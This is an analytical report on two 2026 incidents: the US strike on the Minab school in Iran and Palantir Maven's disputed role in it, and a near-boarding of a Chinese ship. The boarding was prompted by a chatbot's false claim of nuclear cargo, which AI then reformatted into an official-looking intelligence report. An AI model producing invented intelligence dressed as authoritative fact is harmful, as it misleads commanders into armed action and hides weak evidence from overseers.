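Almost everyone who has tried to explain the Minab strike agrees that the target record was out of date, but they disagree about what the software did with it. Some say AI selected the school, while others say it had no part in the error and people failed. A third explanation is that AI sped up targeting so much that nobody caught an old mistake. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry have added a fourth, that staff relied on Maven to catch errors Palantir had not designed it to catch.

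The evidence changed a good deal during the year. In March, reporters relied on leaks from a preliminary investigation and on former officials' knowledge of how targeting normally works. Bloomberg's article in September drew on accounts from people involved in the full inquiry. Some of the firmest statements that AI was not to blame date from March and now look too confident.

### The claim that AI selected the school

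Suspicion fell on AI within days of the strike. Semafor attributes this to earlier news, including reports that US forces had used Claude in capturing the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and the public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that CENTCOM used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" during the strikes. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude hours earlier. People who read about "target identification" and a bombed school in the same week could easily connect the two.

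No public evidence, such as a log, a prompt or an official statement, connects Claude or any other language model to the strike on the school. Defense One cites a Week in Worcester article in which a Defense Department logistics programmer said the department had built a Claude-based system into "many core operational decisions". That describes how widely the department used Claude, not how it chose a particular target. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that, contrary to widespread early accounts, a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing targets. People who name Claude as the cause are guessing, although the targeting files are secret and a model could still have summarised a document about the site.

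The claim also appears in two databases of AI incidents, which look authoritative but only collect news reports and add no evidence of their own. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) says Maven's "algorithmic recommendations" contributed to the attack. An AI wrote that summary, and the page says it should not be treated as the OECD's view. AI Incident Database's *Palantir* page uses more cautious wording, listing the strike under a "purportedly AI-enabled" system that was "reportedly implicated".

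Better evidence about Maven emerged in September. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day of the war. If so, it is fair to say that software selected the site, in the sense of proposing it for that day's strikes.

But someone had labelled the building as military years before Maven recommended it. Maven picked an entry from the existing records, and an ordinary filter for Guard naval sites in southern Iran could have produced the same recommendation without AI. The account is weakest here because nobody has shown that Maven itself assessed whether the building was a school or a naval facility.

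### The claim that people failed and AI had no part

Semafor made this case on 18 March, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They said the Guard compound would have been a deliberate target and had probably come from a list the US built over decades. CENTCOM maintains the list, and military lawyers review it. On this view, the fault lies with the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photos for such lists. Semafor added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts.

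The preliminary military investigation had already pointed to people and records. Turse (2026) wrote in *Pentagon Report* on 11 March that a US "targeting error" had led to the deaths, and people briefed on the findings told CNN that CENTCOM had created the coordinates using outdated DIA intelligence. This is strong evidence of where the mistake began, but it doesn't explain how the site got from the database onto the first morning's target list, a step Maven could have affected.

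Semafor's sources knew a lot about normal practice, but the article gives few facts about this strike and relies on what "would have" happened, what was "likely" and what "common practice" suggests. Its inference that the site was a deliberate target from an old list still looks right. However, Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site weakens Semafor's conclusion that the early speculation about AI "turned out to be wrong".

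In the Semafor article, Reed Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars. He says the cars have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, yet a single crash can turn the public against them. The comparison is reasonable as a warning against judging a technology by one disaster. But while researchers can compare crashes per mile for cars, nobody outside the military can compare wrong strikes per thousand targets with and without Maven. Albergotti acknowledges that automation could, in the grimmest case, "make deadly errors at scale".

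Livingstone's Military Times article, also published by Air Force Times, quoted Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who reached a similar conclusion. Matviyuk had no inside knowledge of the strike, but he thought, based on his experience with semi-autonomous drones, that it was "almost definitely a strike on the [given] coordinates", meaning that the missile went where people had told it to go and the information behind those coordinates was old. He said the main problem was how close the school was to a military site.

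Matviyuk is probably right about the coordinates. The school's closeness to the base is a weaker explanation, because the UN mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact. The location mattered mainly because the school had once been inside the base, so an old description of the base also included the school.

Aero Center and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times always leave the final decision to strike to a human operator. Matviyuk says this is to protect civilians. The rule makes sense for drone pilots, who can often see the target on a video feed and call off the attack if a civilian car appears. A Tomahawk crew launches at stored coordinates from far away and would have had no live view of the school. The rule would have helped at Minab only if the person deciding had also looked at a recent image of the site.

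Matviyuk also says automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets on the Ukrainian front, because both sides camouflage their equipment. He considers it more useful in large offensives against targets in the open, a description that Livingstone thinks may fit Iran's fixed bases. Minab shows the limits of that idea, because the school was in plain view and easy to hit, but it was difficult to know what people used it for.

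The Philadelphia Inquirer column *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (2026) offers a more moral version of this account, arguing that Americans are to blame whether or not AI made a mistake and that the debate about AI obscures this. That may well be correct, but it is a claim about responsibility, so it can't settle whether the software made the deaths more likely.

### The claim that AI sped an old error through

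Kevin Baker, whose essay *Kill Chain* draws on Palantir's demonstrations, made the best-known argument about speed in The Guardian. According to Longreads (2026), he thinks that asking whether Claude picked the school distracts from the real concern. The military has long wanted to shorten the "kill chain", the steps between detecting something and destroying it. In Baker's account, people chose to do this in order to remove humans from the decisions. Each step they remove leaves one fewer chance for someone to notice a mistake.

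Baker also explains why a reviewer might see nothing wrong. The target file described a military facility, and plans "always look complete afterward". He draws on Lucy Suchman, whose 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions* describes how formal procedures hide the work that produces their results. The Minab file could include a location, a function and a written description without showing that the building had become a school.

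His argument helps explain why people blamed AI so quickly. It is simpler to blame a chatbot, a single new culprit, for picking a school than to explain a decision to shorten the process that involved many officials over many years, most of whom did nothing that looked dramatic at the time.

Other experts share the worry about speed. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London, in comments carried by MyJoyOnline, said that prioritizing speed and scale leaves "very little time for meaningful verification of targets". Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the software's output. He added that a design flaw can easily cause much bigger problems now that software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations.

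The account that fits Minab best comes from Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm. He says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that civilian casualties in his experience "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which only copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error. On this view, Maven could have contributed without malfunctioning or inventing anything, by helping people do what they already did, including reusing an old record without questioning it. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

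The main difficulty for this account is that slow reviews also missed the school. The record stayed wrong for about ten years, during which analysts had far more time than in February. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, but that figure is for whole lists, and nobody has said how long anyone spent on the Minab site. Klare reports a broader claim by critics that too much reliance on AI caused targeting errors across Iran, but the evidence he mentions is damage to civilian buildings, which could also result from bad records or a willingness to accept civilian deaths.

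### The claim that staff relied on Maven to catch errors

Bloomberg's sources described many small failures that added up. Chennamkulath's summary of them includes outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Erfan adds that an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February and left staff much less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. Some CENTCOM personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag the old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't.

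These summaries describe two kinds of reliance. EconoTimes says some staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, which is the familiar form of automation bias. Erfan describes a subtler form, in which staff who expected a warning would have taken its absence as a sign that the intelligence was sound. The aircraft-picture experiments by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues did not test this second kind.

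Maven can show the target record and recent satellite images on one map without checking whether they agree. A user who knows that it holds both might well assume, wrongly but understandably, that it compares them. A training course or a note on the screen could have made this clear, but no public account describes what CENTCOM told its staff about it.

Focus, a Ukrainian news outlet that also summarised the Bloomberg article, quotes a Pentagon official involved in the inquiry as saying, in translation, that the military had been confident in its intelligence and that Minab showed one should never be too confident. This is the most direct admission by anyone close to the inquiry. However, the military could have had that confidence in its intelligence without Maven, so the remark supports blaming the old record at least as well as it supports blaming AI.

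CNN reported that the Pentagon's targeting platform showed senior officers alerts about old data, which seems inconsistent with the claim that staff were still waiting for a warning. Both could still be true. The alerts were about the age of the intelligence, while staff may have expected Maven to flag a contradiction, such as a playground on a naval base. The staff who prepared the lists may also not have seen the alerts, since they went to senior officers. Or the alerts may have come from another program, since the public accounts don't identify the platform as Maven. In the first two cases, the commanders overrode a warning, and the staff below them believed that a different check had taken place.

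This account relies on unnamed people, and most of the public detail comes through summaries of one article. It is unclear how many people "some personnel" refers to, and whether any of them handled the Minab target or were describing the general attitude at CENTCOM. The account is still better evidence on this point than the outside experts' views from March, because it comes from people who worked on the inquiry.

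### Palantir's defence

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault for the strike. Its claim about responsibility for the data is well supported, because the DIA maintained the database and CENTCOM decided what to strike.

The second claim is true in a narrow sense, because nobody has shown that Maven failed to work as intended. But software that works as intended can still contribute to an accident if its users misunderstand what it checks. Whether Palantir shares any fault depends on what it told CENTCOM about Maven's limits and how the screen presented old entries, and neither is public.

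After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Erfan treats this as close to an admission, but it is weaker evidence than that, because companies often improve a product after an accident they did not cause. It does suggest that such a check was technically possible and that either Palantir or the Pentagon could have asked for it sooner. Lewis told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

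### Crootof's case for blaming the Pentagon

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Rebecca Crootof (2026), a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues that the problem is a "deeply flawed decision-making process for target selection", whether or not AI was part of it. She thinks bad data probably caused the strike, and that AI can spread the effects of bad data faster and make people more confident in the results. She adds that AI may make operators more comfortable with a hard decision, because a machine seems to have made part of it. But she thinks good design of the whole process can limit most of these risks, and that the Pentagon had begun that work and then scrapped it.

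Her best evidence comes from wars before Maven was widely used. American forces struck a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, killing at least 42 people, and a family in Kabul in 2021. In both cases, she writes, operators read ambiguous information as confirming what they already believed. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm in Afghanistan, and that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians. If people made so many identification errors without this software, removing it would not eliminate them.

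One of Crootof's examples, the USS Vincennes, is weaker. She treats it as a case of people deferring to a machine, and says the ship's Aegis system mislabelled an Iranian airliner as a fighter. Kahn and colleagues say Aegis was right and the crew overrode it. O'Connor writes that later investigations blamed overwhelmed personnel, which fits Kahn's version better. The accident is therefore poor evidence of automation bias, though it shows that people under pressure can ignore good information.

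Crootof's argument also doesn't require the choice offered in her article's title. The Pentagon chose to use Maven, chose the number of targets and decided how much checking to do, so if the inquiry shows that relying on Maven contributed to the deaths, this would strengthen her case against the Pentagon. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former CENTCOM intelligence director, said at a CSIS panel in March that a commander would ultimately be responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer". The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war* reports that Admiral Cooper stressed that humans always make the final call. Both statements are compatible with any of the four accounts, because a person can make the final call on a recommendation from software.

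Crootof also writes that the US protects military contractors from liability for defective products, so the consequences of defects fall on taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians. Contractors such as Palantir still have a reason to satisfy the Pentagon, because they want to win the next contract, but the Pentagon was asking for speed.

### Would the school have been hit anyway?

One way to compare the accounts is to change one thing about the events of February and ask what each account predicts.

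| If this account is right | Without Maven | With Maven at a slower pace | With a corrected record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI selected the school | Probably not hit that day | Perhaps still hit, since Maven would make the same recommendation | Not hit, if Maven relied on the record |
| People failed and AI had no part | Hit | Hit, unless someone used the time to look at new images | Not hit |
| AI sped an old error through | Less likely to be hit | Less likely to be hit | Not hit |
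| Staff relied on Maven to catch errors | Less likely to be hit, if staff did the checks themselves | Perhaps still hit, since staff would go on expecting a warning | Not hit |

In every row, a record correctly identifying the building as a school would almost certainly have taken it off the list, unless planners attacked anyway to hit the senior Iranian commander reported to be there. Under the first account, Maven might also have proposed the site whatever the record said, if it had classified the school as a military building from an image. Nobody has reported that it did this.

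The effect of removing Maven is harder to judge. The site was on an old list, so US forces could have attacked it without new software, though they might not have done so that morning. If CSIS's tenfold increase is right, US forces without Maven would have struck 100 targets on the first day instead of 1,000. If planners had picked those 100 at random from the 1,000, the school would have had a one in ten chance of being hit. But planners don't choose at random. Analysts had considered the base too unimportant to update its listing, which would put it low on a shorter list, while a senior commander at the site would put it near the top. The real increase could also be much smaller than tenfold.

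Iran announced the closure of its schools at 10:15 on the morning of the strike, so missiles fired that night or the next day would probably have hit an empty building. Maven could therefore have contributed to the deaths by making it possible to reach minor targets in the first hours of the war, even if it played no part in misidentifying the school. Neither side pays much attention to this possibility, perhaps because both are mainly arguing about who got the building wrong.

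A slower campaign would have helped in the same way if it had moved the strike on the base to a later day. It would have helped reviewers catch the error only if they had used the extra time to look beyond the existing entry. The alerts are the best evidence that they might have done so, because the pace reportedly led commanders to skip a check the system had prompted them to make. Pentagon leaders set that pace, which Maven made possible.

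The second account is right that people made the error long before Maven could have recommended the site, but it does not follow that AI had no part. If Bloomberg's sources are accurate, Maven moved the old entry onto the list for the first day, and some of the people who should have checked it thought the software would warn them. The evidence that speed contributed is a little stronger than the evidence that misplaced reliance did, because the alerts connect speed to a targeting decision that led to the school strike.

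## The false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship

Later in the same war, in spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Just before the operation, officials discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The chatbot had generated the false claim itself, whereas the record behind the Minab strike was an outdated description of a real building.

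CNN broke the story on 18 September. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) relies on four anonymous people familiar with the episode. Lillis and Cohen write that the intelligence report "immediately set off alarm bells" as it circulated across the military. Many outlets repeated the story within days, but they drew on CNN, so their coverage doesn't make it any more certain.

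### From the manifest to the boarding party

The analyst who wrote the report worked for US Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's special forces. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) says the analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo list into a chatbot. That intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. A CNN passage quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) says the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals held by the government. The chatbot answered that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons.

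The analyst didn't notice the mistake and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Commanders treated the report as accurate and began planning to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board. Officials only then looked more closely at the report, found that AI had helped produce it, and stopped the operation.

Not all of CNN's sources described every step. The longest extract from CNN's report, in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), gives these numbers.

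| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| US forces planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding preparations |
| Officials found the chatbot's error just before the operation | No number given |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

Some summaries blur these differences. Ynet attributes the aircraft and the boarding preparations to all four sources. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* makes a more important mistake by stating that a special operations analyst discovered the use of AI. In CNN's account, the analyst wrote the report with a chatbot's help, and other officials later discovered the problem.

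### What is still unknown

No public account names the chatbot, and CNN could not establish whether it was a commercial product or a government system. A government system seems more likely, because the chatbot drew on secret intelligence in government databases. A commercial chatbot could have used that material only if somebody had copied it in, which would have been a serious security breach. The distinction may not matter much for accuracy, because an official told CNN that a government chatbot would probably be a copy of a commercial one with government intelligence added, according to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*.

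CNN also couldn't find out what the ship was carrying. The evidence that the report was wrong is therefore the officials' conclusion, which reached the public through anonymous sources. The officials had good reason to be careful, since calling off the operation would have let the shipment through if the report had been right. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, adds that CNN did not say where the ship was headed.

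How close the troops came to boarding the ship is hard to judge. "Preparing to board" could describe troops in a helicopter near the ship or troops collecting their equipment on a base. The aircraft might have been carrying a boarding team or watching the ship. Nobody has said how many minutes or hours remained, or whether a commander had given the final order.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says the Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not respond to CNN, while Raw Story says they "declined to comment". Neither account includes a denial. CENTCOM did not immediately answer AFP's questions, and no official appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the story since.

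The Chinese government seems to have stayed silent too. Xi Jinping was due in Washington on 24 September, six days after the story appeared, and AI was on the agenda, so both governments had a reason to avoid a public argument. The Chinese reaction came from experts in Global Times, a state-run newspaper. In Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), Shen Yi of Fudan University called for arrangements to keep technical failures from growing into security crises, which he said the two countries could make without sharing military models or sensitive data.

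### How a chatbot can misidentify cargo

A language model writes an answer piece by piece, using patterns from its training to predict what text is likely to come next. The result is usually sensible because true statements are common in the training text and in the documents a user supplies. But a false statement can fit the patterns equally well, and a model can describe the contents of a shipping container without checking what is inside. Engineers call such errors hallucinations.

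This kind of mistake is easy to make with cargo lists. A manifest may describe goods in two or three words, and many industrial products, such as vacuum pumps, carbon fibre and high-strength steel, have civilian uses but can also go into machines that enrich uranium. A model that reads "vacuum pumps" alongside intercepted messages about a weapons programme could write a fluent paragraph connecting the two. It could also confuse two companies with similar names. A user can make such mistakes more likely by asking whether the cargo could be for a bomb, because the question suggests an answer.

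Nobody has published the analyst's question or the chatbot's reply, so it isn't clear what went wrong. The chatbot may have invented an item that was not on the manifest or drawn a bad conclusion from one that was, or the error may have had another cause. An analyst could catch an invented item by checking the manifest. A bad conclusion about a listed item is harder to catch because the analyst would need to know something about pumps or steel.

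False alarms are also a particular problem when the thing people are looking for is rare. If p is the share of ships that really carry nuclear components, and f is the share of innocent ships that the chatbot wrongly flags, then the chance that a flagged ship is guilty is

p / (p + f × (1 − p))

assuming that the chatbot never misses a guilty ship. Say that one ship in 10,000 is guilty and the chatbot wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 10,000 ships it would flag the guilty one and about 100 innocent ones, so a flag would be right about 1% of the time. The analyst may have had earlier reasons to suspect this ship. If those reasons raised the starting chance to one in 100, a flag would be right about half the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a chatbot that is right about 99% of innocent ships can still be a poor basis for an armed boarding.

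Intelligence agencies knew about the problem well before 2026. In Fortune (2024), the CIA's technology chief compared models that hallucinate to a "crazy, drunk friend". As The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* points out, newer models make things up less often, but they still make mistakes.

A claim is also harder to check when it draws partly on secret intercepts, because fewer people are allowed to see them. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* describes an earlier military trial in which marines sailing in the Pacific used generative AI to go through thousands of unclassified articles, reports, images and videos. If a summary of a news article looks odd, almost anyone in the unit can open the article.

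### How the written report hid the weak evidence

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A cautious reader knows to doubt an answer that visibly comes from a chatbot. Once the analyst had put the answer into the standard format, it looked like the reports that commanders rely on every day. The new format added no evidence, so the report was no more likely to be right than the original answer.

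Careful intelligence analysts separate what a source said from what they inferred, and state how confident they are in their conclusions. No public account says whether this report was written that way. Officials learned of AI's role only when they examined the report closely, which suggests that it was not clearly labeled as AI-assisted. A language model can easily write in the firm tone of an official document even when the evidence is weak.

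The mixture of sources could have misled readers too. A commander who saw a reference to signals intelligence might reasonably have assumed that someone had intercepted a message about the cargo, when the intercept might have been about something else and only the chatbot's answer linked it to the ship. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Global Times that analysts should keep to their old discipline of checking information against several sources. The chatbot had already used several sources, so analysts would have needed to check whether more than one of them independently supported the claim about the cargo.

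### The check that worked

Officials stopped the operation after tracing the claim to its source. It isn't clear why they checked. If a routine review before the boarding required it, the military had a working safeguard, though a very late one. If one official happened to find the report odd, officials avoided the boarding largely by luck, and the next false report might get through.

The analyst might have caught the error earlier by comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest, as might a colleague by asking for the evidence before the report went out. No public account describes a review at that stage. Schuler writes, citing CNN, that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output. TechSpot adds that analysts reportedly face growing pressure to use AI to send out reports faster.

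Commanders also had a reason to act before the report was checked, because a ship keeps moving and waiting for a full check might have lost them the chance to stop real nuclear components. It would have been sensible to start preparing while someone checked the report, but the checking seems to have begun only when the preparations were nearly complete.

Planning the interception and moving people and aircraft took time, which gave officials a chance to find the mistake. If they had missed it, the boarding team would probably have found it when they searched the cargo, though by then American troops would have been on a Chinese ship. A missile strike on a building doesn't include a search that could reveal such a mistake.

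### A new falsehood and an old record

The errors in the ship report and the Minab school strike began quite differently, but some coverage treats them as two examples of the same AI problem. TechSpot, for instance, moves straight from the chatbot's mistake to Minab.

| | Minab school | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | The school was still part of a naval base | The cargo included nuclear weapons components |
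| Where it came from | A description that was probably once accurate | A chatbot's new answer |
| What could have exposed it | A recent image or a public map | The manifest and the original intelligence |
| Role of AI | Disputed; Maven reportedly recommended the site | A chatbot made the error, and AI helped to write the report |
| Result | More than 150 people killed | Operation called off |

Connecting the military's systems is an obvious response to the Minab strike, but it could make errors like the false ship report more likely. The Decoder reported that in the Minab case, an analyst's correct observation was in a tool with no link to the target database. Better connections would help the military find true information it already has, but they would also give a chatbot more unrelated facts to combine. The chatbot in the ship case could already draw on public information and secret databases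 together, and it combined them into something false.

A ban on chatbots would probably have prevented the false report about the ship, and updating old records would have helped the school, but neither measure would have helped in both cases. Going back to the evidence before using force, instead of relying on a document that looks complete, would have helped in both. The analyst may have failed to do so because of automation bias. Commanders had a different problem, because they apparently didn't know they were relying on AI.

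It is also harder to clear AI of blame for the false ship report than for the Minab strike, because the software produced the error. Semafor's sources could say that people made the error at Minab and that software at most passed it on. The analyst who chose to use the software, believed its answer and sent it out with the authority of an intelligence report still shares the blame, as does the organisation that allowed this.

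### Did it "almost start a war"?

The phrase comes from one source, but it quickly became the story's main point. Campbell's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (2026) used it in the headline, as did Slashdot and TechSpot. CNN was more careful, writing that an operation against a Chinese vessel "could have risked spiraling into an armed conflict".

For a boarding to lead to war, the crew or Chinese forces would probably have had to resist, or Beijing would have had to respond with force later. Both governments would then have had to let the fighting spread, and each had strong reasons not to. The Maritime Executive's assessment is more convincing: a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but because officials caught the error in time, the actual result was "merely a misuse of resources".

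Intelligence agencies have been wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo before, without using AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none of the chemicals. China was furious and demanded an apology, but the two countries did not fight. However, China had agreed to the inspection, and a surprise armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been considerably more dangerous.

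### What critics made of the case

The story appeared during a heated debate about whether AI could escape human control, after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic over that fear. Several people cited the story to argue that the nearer danger is people believing false AI output. Patty Nieberg, a reporter at the military news site Task & Purpose, wrote that AI would not kill people directly yet and that the danger was people "too lazy to check", according to Raw Story's *‘Truly alarming’* (2026). Travis Akers, a retired Navy intelligence officer, blamed the Pentagon as a whole and called it "an absolute wreck".

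Nieberg is right that someone should have checked, but "lazy" may be unfair to an analyst working under pressure in wartime. The word also makes the problem sound like one person's bad habit, when analysts had no common standard for verifying a chatbot's answer. The case is good evidence that false AI output can already send armed forces into action, though it doesn't help much in estimating how likely the more extreme dangers are.

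TechSpot reports that US officials told CNN the military had run into other AI hallucinations. The Maritime Executive makes the slightly stronger claim that "comparable errors" had happened before. Neither gives an example, so the earlier errors could range from a wrong date in a summary to another false report that set forces moving. The number of AI-assisted reports is also secret, so it is impossible to say how often they contain serious mistakes or whether analysts working without AI make fewer.

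## What the law requires and who can be held responsible

The Minab strike probably broke the rule that attackers must check what they are about to hit. But breaking a rule of war is not always a crime. For example, captors must let prisoners of war have musical instruments, but no war crimes law appears to punish a refusal (Rona, 2026, *The Iranian School Strike*). Whether the strike was a crime depends mainly on what the individuals who approved the target knew at the time.

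### The rules and which of them bind the United States

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, comes from treaties and from custom, meaning practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them. The fullest rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts several of its main rules as custom. The Pentagon explains how it interprets these rules in its Law of War Manual.

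Under the principle of distinction, forces may attack only military objectives. Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz's Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* explains that the Pentagon's Law of War Manual defines a military objective the same way as Additional Protocol I, and that this definition reflects customary law, which binds all states. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so what the building was ten years earlier doesn't count.

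The Protocol also requires attackers to presume that a school is civilian when in doubt. The United States long denied that customary law included such a presumption. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, points out that since a 2023 update the Manual has described a legal duty to presume civilian status unless the available information indicates a military objective. Kumar works for Human Rights Watch, which called for a war crimes investigation a week after the strike.

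The duty of precaution requires planners to do "everything feasible" to verify a target. The United States accepts this duty, but the Manual treats it as one of reasonable diligence, exercised in good faith on the information available at the time. Kumar writes that France, Australia, the Netherlands and Côte d'Ivoire interpret the duty more strictly, as requiring accurate intelligence about protected sites and civilians' daily routines before an attack.

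| Rule | What attackers must do | US position | At Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only military objectives | Accepts it as custom | The building was a school, but planners apparently believed it was military |
| Presumption | Treat a school as civilian in case of doubt | In the Manual since 2023 | Matters if anyone had reason to doubt the record |
| Proportionality | Call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage | Accepts it as custom | Planners may have expected no civilians in the building |
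| Precaution | Do everything feasible to verify the target | Accepts it as custom, as reasonable diligence | Probably broken |

### How the rules apply to the school

The school was not a military objective on 28 February. The UN mission found no evidence that anyone was using it for military purposes. But the rule on distinction concerns what attackers mean to hit, and Rona doubts that US forces broke it if they honestly believed the building belonged to the Guard.

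The presumption offers little protection when nobody has doubts. The alerts that CNN's sources described should have raised doubts, because a ten-year-old description is weak evidence of a building's current use.

Rona thinks proportionality was not at issue, because planners who expected to hit a naval building did not expect to harm children and so had no such harm to weigh against the military advantage. That reasoning applies to the aim point on the school, but the strikes on the base next door still required an estimate of the harm to people nearby. No public evidence shows that planners knew about the school, but if they did and were aiming at the Iranian commander reported to be there, proportionality would become the central question.

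The US position is weakest on precaution. Rona writes that the attack "almost certainly" violated this rule, because looking at the site would have revealed the mistake. Former senior law-of-war advisers to the US Army disagree in Just Security's *In Response to the Letter by International Law Experts*. They were responding to more than 100 legal experts who wrote on 2 April that the strike probably violated the law. The former advisers argue that a mistake is lawful if it was reasonable, and that nobody had shown why the commander should have distrusted the intelligence. They also cite the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, which accepts that people who order long-range attacks must rely on information from others.

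This is a good defence for a commander who received a target file that showed no problems. It is weaker for the military as a whole, because the duty also covers the people who plan attacks, and the Pentagon's own rules called for checks of old targets. If CNN is right that the system alerted senior officers that the intelligence needed vetting again, the strike probably broke even the American version of the rule.

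Iran also had duties. Amnesty International (2026) called on Iranian authorities to move civilians away from military objectives as far as feasible. Locating a school beside a Revolutionary Guard base put children at risk, but it didn't release the United States from checking the target.

### When a mistake becomes a crime

A deliberate attack on a school is clearly a war crime, while an honest and reasonable mistake usually is not. The argument about Minab concerns recklessness, which falls between the two. The former advisers define recklessness as being aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and going ahead anyway. Negligence is less serious, because a negligent person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed.

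Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a conviction. Kumar cites the International Committee of the Red Cross, which counts reckless acts as wilful, and the 2003 Galić judgment of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that a person who "recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully". But the US military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. The former advisers add that recklessness is arguably not enough under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC).

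Failing to take precautions is also not a separate ICC crime. Rona, who helped draft the court's definitions of crimes, says the drafters deliberately left it out because they considered the standard too vague. A prosecutor would have to show that the failure amounted to another crime, such as an indiscriminate attack, one that its planners did not direct at a specific military objective.

Amnesty said on 16 March that if US forces had failed to take precautions for the civilians likely to be affected, the strike "would amount to recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack" and would require a war crimes investigation. Human Rights Watch (2026) had called the attack unlawful on 7 March, before the preliminary US findings became public.

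The evidence for recklessness has grown since then. The former advisers wrote that a case might be viable if it emerged that someone had "ignored alerts to doubts about the intelligence", and CNN's July report describes almost exactly that. But the alerts were general, so they don't prove that any officer knew this building might be a school.

How much risk did a commander have to be aware of? Suppose that 1% of old entries are wrong, and that the errors are independent of each other. The risk for any one target is 1%, which might seem acceptable in a war. But for a list of 1,000 targets, the chance of at least one error is

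1 − 0.99^1000

or more than 99.99%. A commander who approved the whole list without the missing checks would be nearly certain to hit something by mistake, even though no single strike looked very dangerous. The numbers are invented, and a court might still insist on looking at each target separately. It would be hard to call the risk justified, though, if a few minutes with a recent image could have removed much of it.

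Kumar also sees the cuts to civilian-harm staff as possible evidence of recklessness. The best support for this is that CENTCOM itself warned against the cuts, so Pentagon leaders can't easily claim that nobody told them of the risk. A prosecutor would still have to connect the cuts to Minab, for instance by showing that the lost staff would have reviewed the site.

The biggest obstacle is that no public account identifies one person who knew about both the 2019 note and the alerts.

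### The UN mission's finding

The Human Rights Council created the fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022, mainly to investigate abuses by the Iranian government. The mission's September 2026 report also accuses that government of crimes against humanity, which makes it harder to dismiss the mission as friendly to Tehran.

The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack at Minab. It relied on the images, witness accounts and munition analysis that point to a Tomahawk aimed at the school. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt normally required for a conviction. Fact-finding bodies often use it to decide whether a case deserves a criminal investigation.

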